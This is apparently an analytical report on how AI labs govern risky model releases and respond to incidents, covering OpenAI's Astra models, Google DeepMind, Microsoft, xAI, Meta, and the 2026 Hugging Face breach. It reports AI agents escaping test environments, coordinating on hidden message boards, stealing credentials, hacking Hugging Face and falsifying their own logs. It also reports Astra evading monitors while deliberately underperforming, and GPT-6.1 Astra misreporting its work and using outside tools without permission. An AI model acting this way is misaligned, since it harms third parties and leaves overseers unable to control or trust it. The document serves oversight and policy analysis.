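OpenAI's next major decision involved a more dangerous model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before from internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on the tools the model could use.

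Eleven days later, that work was still on hold until staff could move it to the new systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees OpenAI's safety work, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took. This is a well-designed way to enforce the rules, because the team that wants to get back to work has to do the repairs first and nobody has to argue for a new pause each week.

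The pause was narrower than a literal reading of the framework might suggest, since the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. But it says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If it had done the same with Astra, the requirement to halt development would have applied on 7 August.

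OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, even if it could argue that it met the rule by specifying its new controls. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and that update would have been a good opportunity to define what a Critical standard requires. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said on 18 August that the framework, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

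OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. In the same post, OpenAI announced that its safeguards were good enough for a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a release date. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

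For the public version of Astra, OpenAI limited the advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It trained the model to refuse more requests, applied tighter limits to accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. Glaese admitted that these measures might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. A restricted release like this is one of the Safety Advisory Group's options when it thinks a full release is too dangerous.

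The evidence OpenAI published for its decision is mixed. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still need to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

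However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. That is a fair qualification, but a clean test result is weaker evidence when the model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that made its release decision harder to defend.

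The company also added a check well before release. Staff can't start using a model internally until it has passed an alignment evaluation. Unlike the 2025 rule on large-scale internal use, this check doesn't require anyone to interpret a clause about autonomy.

OpenAI's own evaluators and experts raised the problem with Astra, but it is less clear who made the decision. The framework assigns it to the chief executive or his designee, but in all three posts OpenAI refers only to "we" and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. The main facts come from the company, though Glaese's explanation of how the pause affected staff comes from press reports. Outsiders cannot check whether the advisory group recommended release, whether any member objected, or whether the board committee asked for a delay.

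### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report by Maxwell Zeff that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the new model was worse than Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

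Neither fault is a Tracked Category, but both matter under the framework. When a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards against misalignment, a team can argue that it shows very few signs of deception, or that it reliably follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have weakened both arguments. The team could still have used monitoring and restricted access, but it would have relied on them more heavily, and Astra had already shown that it could sometimes get past the monitors.

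OpenAI seems to have learned something from GPT-4o, since this time it acted when internal testers raised a concern about a model's behaviour. But that model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had also done badly on formal alignment tests, so OpenAI didn't have to weigh the testers' concern against good scores. It remains unclear whether such a concern alone could stop a launch, as OpenAI promised in 2025 that it could.

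Stopping this model was also easier than stopping most. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He has a point, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI already had Astra on the market and hoped to train future models from the same base, so much of the investment would not be wasted. It would be harder to stop a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted.

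OpenAI confirmed in November 2026 that it had held the model back, and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The specific faults and the researchers' role in finding them come from the *Wall Street Journal* report, which relied partly on Jain's interview. The newspaper described the release as scrapped, while "held back" leaves open a later release. OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision or whether the board committee took part.

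### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also separates the specialists who test a model from the bodies that approve its release. Its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, reached its third version in September 2025. It sets "critical capability levels", similar to OpenAI's thresholds, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind tests for warning signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches an "alert threshold", staff prepare a response plan.

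If the model reaches the critical level itself, staff must write a safety case, and the company may make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The third version extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google named several bodies that might approve a response plan. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior executives, reviews Google DeepMind's research and products. The AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on the risks of very powerful AI and periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework. A third council belongs to Google itself.

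As at OpenAI, the council members work for the company. Google's framework is less specific about how the decision is made, because it doesn't specify which council decides in a given case or what happens if two councils disagree. It also has no equivalent of OpenAI's board committee. These gaps help explain why SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a low score for risk governance.

Google drew public criticism in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The company released the model on 25 March, and Obsolete noted about three weeks later that it still hadn't published one, although many people considered the model the most capable in the world. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing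 the company of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

The rule about safety cases applies to general availability, so Google can postpone that review by calling a release experimental. The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was labelled experimental, so an attacker could have misused it just as easily as after a full launch. Google later reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level. Google did run safety tests, and an experimental release can be a sensible way to find faults before a full launch.

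## Product teams and central review at Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Release rules do little good if a product team can launch without following them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed bad behaviour by its chatbot Grok on unauthorised changes. The same year, Meta planned to let software carry out up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Meta's staff had also formally approved chatbot rules that the company partly disowned after reporters asked about them.

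### The India test

Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement to the British government for that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. Microsoft added that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had already gone through this process.

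But some people had used GPT-4 before the board reviewed it. Roose (2024) reported this in the *New York Times* in June 2024, based on an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

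Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the tests in India had not used any OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with approval from a predecessor of the board. After the article appeared, Microsoft did "more research" and withdrew the denial. Shaw then said that Bing had run a "small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand, though Microsoft obtained approval later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article contains only the denial.

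Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft has confirmed the most important parts, that it used the model and skipped the review. Shaw's quoted statements don't cover how the board reacted. Microsoft also had to do research to find out which model its own search engine had used about a year and a half earlier, which is worrying. With a complete register of live models, it could have looked this up.

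The trial produced useful warnings. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, users were already complaining in November 2022. Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023, and the chatbot again behaved erratically in long conversations, so the company limited conversations to five turns. If the safety board had been following the trial, it would have had about three months to ask for fixes.

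A *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026 reported that OpenAI had advised against the trial and that Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew of the plan, whereas Kokotajlo says the board learned of the trial from reports of strange behaviour. Both accounts could be true if the people who gave the advice assumed that Microsoft had taken it.

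OpenAI's directors had learned of the trial by November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led to that decision. According to former director Tasha McCauley's testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman was not a dependable source on the safety board's work. Courthouse News reports that she said Altman had told the directors the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one. McCauley was on the board that fired Altman, so she has an interest in defending the decision. The directors could have avoided the dispute by getting the safety board's records directly instead of relying on Altman's summary.

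A technical block would have prevented the India test. Microsoft ran the model without approval, so approval evidently did not control access to it. The companies could have put the model behind a service like OpenAI's Control Room, so that Bing got no output from it without an approval. Microsoft would have had to accept this on its own servers, which is a lot to ask of a partner, but it had already agreed to the reviews. Regularly checking live systems against approvals would have taken less work, but it would have found the test only after users had started talking to the model, though probably before the complaints reached the board.

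UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that Microsoft has since joined Google and xAI in backing government-led testing of AI models. Government testers may well find dangers that a company has missed. But they depend on the company to tell them which models it is about to use, and in 2022 Microsoft used a model without first getting approval from its own joint board.

### Grok's standing instructions

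A chatbot's system prompt is the written instructions that the model receives before it answers users. Changing the prompt requires no new training, so an employee with the right access can affect every later answer by editing one sentence.

Someone edited Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked theory, in reply to unrelated questions.

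xAI said the change had violated its policies and "core values", and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review. It reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, but did not name the person responsible. It had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

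This explanation blames an individual, but it also reveals a weakness in the company's controls. If one person could change the prompt without a reviewer, review was effectively optional. xAI had good reason to check whether this was possible after the February incident.

IT-Online reproduces the three measures that xAI promised in May. xAI would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would introduce "additional checks and measures" to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

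The second promise is the most important, and a technical block would be the best way to keep it. Grok's servers would load a new prompt only if someone other than the person who edited it had approved that exact text. xAI could also have a program compare the live prompt with the last approved version every minute and alert the security team to any difference, which would catch an administrator with enough access to turn off the block. xAI's statement does not specify whether its new checks work like this or only require employees to ask first.

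Publishing Grok's prompts helps outsiders only if the published text is the text Grok is using. A program that automatically publishes the live text would ensure this.

Later incidents don't clearly show whether the prompt review works, because not all of them involved the prompt. In August 2026, users discovered that Grok would repeat whatever they had written in their profiles, including false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or other harmful text in material that a model reads. Reviewing employees' edits would not have stopped it, because the text came from users. X quickly deleted the posts and banned some accounts, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI. The explanation came from Grok itself, which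 is poor evidence because chatbots are unreliable sources on their own errors.

The same article mentions that Grok had on another occasion called itself a mechanised Adolf Hitler. The public saw those posts before the company removed them. This shows the limits of a monitoring team that responds to answers after Grok has posted them, though it doesn't prove that anyone evaded the prompt review.

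The most serious incident involved sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that people used Grok to create and post about three million of them on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. About 23,000 may have depicted children. The total averages more than three images a second, too many for a monitoring team to examine one by one. The group also found that nearly 30% of the images of children it had identified were still available a week later.

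On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, and several related companies over these images. According to a Russian news report, *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026), the states allege that the companies promoted Grok's ability to make explicit images without adequate limits and misled the public about its safety. Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each violation of its consumer protection law. The company replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent are unacceptable. It said it has strengthened its protections, blocks requests that break its rules, and passes information to the police. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

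Much of the case concerns "Spicy Mode", a setting the company itself offered. If managers had approved it, an auditor comparing live features with approvals would have found nothing wrong. The company needed a reviewer who could refuse to release the feature until it had adequate limits on pictures of real people and children.

Such a reviewer might have had little support at xAI. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of American reporting from February 2026, quotes two former employees. One called safety a dead field at xAI, and the other said Musk was trying to make the model less restrained because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Two anonymous critics can't speak for everyone at xAI, but Musk's testimony at the 2026 OpenAI trial also reflects poorly on the company. He admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's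 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. A reviewer would add little protection in a dispute with Musk if he could overrule the reviewer's refusals.

The company, now called SpaceXSI, reportedly disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean the product has been discontinued. If it continues, someone else will have to maintain its safeguards. The article also reports that Musk asked engineers to justify their use of computing power and warned that they could be dismissed for wasting it. SpaceXSI could ask for proof of safety approval at the same time and withhold computing power from teams without it.

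### Meta's questionnaire

Until 2025, product teams at Meta generally needed approval from human risk assessors before releasing a feature to billions of users. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, requires the company to review its products for privacy. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, 2025) draws on internal documents to describe a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

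Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system then gives an "instant decision" that lists the risk areas and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements and can then launch.

Suppose a team wants a chatbot to remember its earlier conversations with teenagers. On the questionnaire, the team answers "no" to whether the feature collects new personal data, because Meta already stores the conversations. The system therefore doesn't require a way to delete the chatbot's memories. The team can truthfully confirm that it has met every requirement, and the project never reaches a human assessor, who might have asked what the chatbot would remember.

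A project can still get a human review if it involves new risks or the product team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to request one. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and what it calls integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union.

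EMARKETER cites a February 2025 report in The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay products. If they did, even projects that reached a human reviewer would face a weaker check than before.

Meta's best argument for automating reviews is the number of them. In its undated *Privacy progress update*, Meta says it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. Many of these must raise the same questions, and software can apply a rule about deleting data more consistently than dozens of reviewers can. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company needs more AI to move quickly and maintain quality, but that humans should check the systems.

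Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, agreed that automation could streamline reviews, but said quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, he said, and the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen some earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. A former Meta employee called the automation plan almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of new products regularly reveals problems that Meta should have taken more seriously.

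Meta says privacy is now core to how it evaluates its engineers. That partly answers the criticism from Krieger, who left in 2022, but an engineer can value privacy and still not recognise an unfamiliar risk. The decision to ask for human review is the weakest part of the process, because it relies on the team to notice that its project is unusual. Meta could instead let central reviewers choose which projects to review, and require human review for anything involving children or a new AI ability.

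Meta said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human assesses, but it did not tell NPR how many it checks or what the auditors look for. If software decided 90% of 1,800 reviews a month, it would make 19,440 decisions a year, and a small random sample could easily miss a rare but serious mistake. The auditors therefore need to pick out the projects that could do the most harm, as with major model releases.

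Auditors would also have to compare the questionnaire answers with the live product, including what data it stores and who can use it. If an auditor only entered the same answers into the same system, the chatbot project above would pass again. Checking the product would catch the mistake even though the team had completed every step.

SaferAI gave Meta's AI safety policy no credit for internal audit, but Meta has people who could do such audits. For privacy, it has an internal audit function, a team that tries to break Meta's own safeguards, an outside assessor, and a board committee of independent directors that meets at least once a quarter. Meta also says it sends new products not covered by existing requirements, such as some AI features, to senior experts, whose decisions then become requirements for later projects.

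In October 2025, Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Automation may well have reduced the routine work, but auditing the software and examining difficult cases still take experienced people.

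By March 2026, Meta had extended its privacy reviews into a company-wide programme centred on AI. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that AI fills in documents, searches code for problems while engineers are writing it, and in most cases does a "first pass" that experts then check for accuracy. Searching the code should help with wrong answers on questionnaires, since the system no longer has to rely entirely on what the team reports. But Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and he doesn't specify whether the experts check every case or only some.

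An internal programme soon showed why Meta needs to keep checking after launch. In April 2026, the company began recording keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots on American employees' work laptops to supply data for its AI models. It paused the programme on 22 June, after an internal security review found that the data, including private conversations, had been left accessible across roughly 45,000 database tables, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers*. Internal checking worked as it should in that Meta's own staff found the problem and the company paused the programme, but they found it about two months after launch.

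Meta has also released some figures comparing its AI with people, though for moderating posts rather than reviewing products. In *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a company spokesperson says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10% more violations. Employees reply that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both claims could be true, because a system can improve on average while doing worse in some languages. Product reviews could have a similar problem, since one mistaken rule in the software could affect every project it applies to.

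### The chatbot rules that passed review

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules also allowed chatbots to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false statements as long as they labelled them as untrue. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what they should accept from the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

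Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Other passages that Reuters had questioned were still in place.

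The passages don't appear to be a drafting error. The document forbade the chatbot to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had considered how it might talk to children and set the limit in the wrong place, and several departments accepted it. Perhaps few of the people who signed had read all 200 pages, or each department assumed that another was responsible for child safety. They may also have read the passages and seen nothing wrong.

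Meta had fully signed off on a policy that its own spokesman couldn't defend. Senator Markey's office published a letter to Meta that treated the delay in changing the rules as evidence that the company had no regard for child safety. That goes too far, since companies that care about safety can also approve bad rules.

A technical block would not have helped, and it might have prevented a conscientious engineer from making the chatbot stricter without permission. Comparing the live chatbot with the approved rules would have shown that it was behaving as intended. Meta's automated product reviews could have made the problem worse if they had treated the document as a source of requirements, because every chatbot that followed it would have passed.

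The document needed a reviewer with expertise in child safety and the authority to reject it entirely. That person could have compared it with Meta's existing ban on sexual role play between adults and minors, and tested its examples on people who had not helped draft them. Meta could also have required the reviewer to sign the section on children separately, so that responsibility for it was not spread across several departments.

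Meta later restricted its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romantic subjects with teenagers, according to The Decoder. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised standards, so outsiders could not check what else had changed.

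## Stopping work after AI agents left their test environments

At Microsoft, xAI and Meta, employees or whole teams went around a review or passed one that was too weak. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with rule-breaking by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software. During cybersecurity tests, agents at both companies left the environments that should have contained them and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies then stopped some of their own research. The incidents tested whether monitoring would catch the agents, whether warnings would reach someone with authority, and how quickly that person could stop the work.

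### The July attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the damage came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They got past several technical controls, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

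OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August 2026, a blog post called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The table combines the dates they give.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another, then reached the internet without permission. | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. |
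| 26 to 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to a shared internal service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the service. | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests. |
| 8 to 10 July | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and shared exposed Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI did not detect this at the time. |
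| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. |
| 16 to 17 July | Agents continued to target OpenAI's own network. | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected. |
| 19 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
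| 20 to 21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

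Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Scientific American reports that the company credited its own AI with an integral part in detecting and investigating the breach. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring did not directly detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, where agents were carrying out a separate intrusion. The next day, staff investigating that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, and that OpenAI's systems had appeared in its investigation. If the agents had not also targeted OpenAI's network, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover that it was responsible.

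### The warnings that didn't travel

OpenAI had at least three chances to examine its agents' behavior more closely. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. The team also saw agents on the internet when they shouldn't have been. On 26 May, in unrelated research, agents used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting those pages to the July attack.

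A more specific warning came in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders worked out that agents taking the ExploitGym test were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

When the service crashed in July, the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the crash as a security fault. Staff removed credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. If the leaders had known what the team in May and the responders in June knew, they might have asked why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating.

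Escalation was the main failure, and more monitoring would not have been enough to fix it. The June alert worked and staff traced it to the right test, but their findings never reached the people who later decided to restart testing. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone hid the information, as Wells Fargo's auditors did. OpenAI now concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, though in the technical report it says only that they "could have".

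Monitoring did have a large gap, though. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read the reasoning that models write as they work, for most internal use of coding agents and many of the largest training runs, but not for these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors for its review of the incident using what it already knew about the agents' behaviour, and a familiar kind of misconduct is easier to catch than a new one.

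The agents' access also threatened OpenAI's monitoring. They could read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems, including credentials for sensors in its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer can't treat a monitor as an independent check if the agents it watches can get the means to interfere with it.

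OpenAI later adopted a rule that staff should pause work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. This rule would probably have changed the outcome in June. The responders knew the alert was genuine, so they would have had to pause the test even if they thought it was harmless.

The rule only helps if OpenAI classes the alert as severe enough. In August it was still writing the severity levels, and it listed unauthorised coordination between agents as one possible trigger. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the agents. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Even with an hour's delay, responders would have had a chance to act before most of the agents joined. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody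 answers the alert.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

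METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. It concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions to their tasks, though it also describes their interest in the scoring.

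The three investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work to review, far too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated, though always on a small scale. An auditor who wants to know what an agent did therefore can't rely only on the agent's own record, and needs logs from machines that the agent can't alter.

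The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The June alert fell within those dates, but the investigators' task was to study the agents, and almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later. Their task also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. So no one independent of OpenAI has publicly explained why staff let the test continue in June.

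OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redactions. I think METR was right to disclose this concern, because any evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter will feel the same pressure.

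### California's lawsuit

California may be able to ask the questions that METR and Redwood couldn't. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

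The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control, which could range from briefly reaching a forbidden website to breaking into another company. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, which would explain why the complaint doesn't describe them more fully.

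Other evidence supports the broader claim that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That figure can't confirm the one in the lawsuit, because one incident can affect many organisations and others may affect none.

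The state's account of how OpenAI discovered its loss of control is hard to reconcile with the company's own. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says the investigation that uncovered its agents' role began with its own alert of 19 July. Hugging Face's announcement three days earlier hadn't identified the attacker. OpenAI's timeline is more precise, but it doesn't excuse the company for missing the attack while it was happening.

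OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him saying OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

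He has a point about other developers, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. But common problems can still result from negligence. OpenAI will find it harder to answer whether it should have acted on the warnings it had, and its concession about early signals may help the state.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. The case could also reveal the records of the June decision, including what the on-call staff knew and whether they thought they had authority to stop the test.

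### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack, and announced its involvement a day later. That was quick, but OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack had ended, so it could not warn Hugging Face sooner.

Since then, OpenAI has been adding rules on misaligned behaviour to its plan for responding to AI safety incidents. The new rules should make clear who decides whether to tell affected outsiders, "where appropriate". That phrase, from OpenAI's published outline, leaves the company a lot of discretion, and the outline sets no deadline for telling those outsiders or the public. Pusateri's description of the newer framework covers identifying misbehaviour but not disclosure.

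OpenAI could set itself a deadline for telling affected organisations, such as 24 hours after finding evidence that an agent had entered their systems. To check compliance, an auditor would need to know only when OpenAI found the evidence and when it sent the message. The deadline would also discourage staff from waiting until they fully understood an incident, which took weeks in this case.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when it restarted

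OpenAI has announced four major stops to training or internal use in 2026. It restarted the work each time, though the restart was only partial at first for the internal model.

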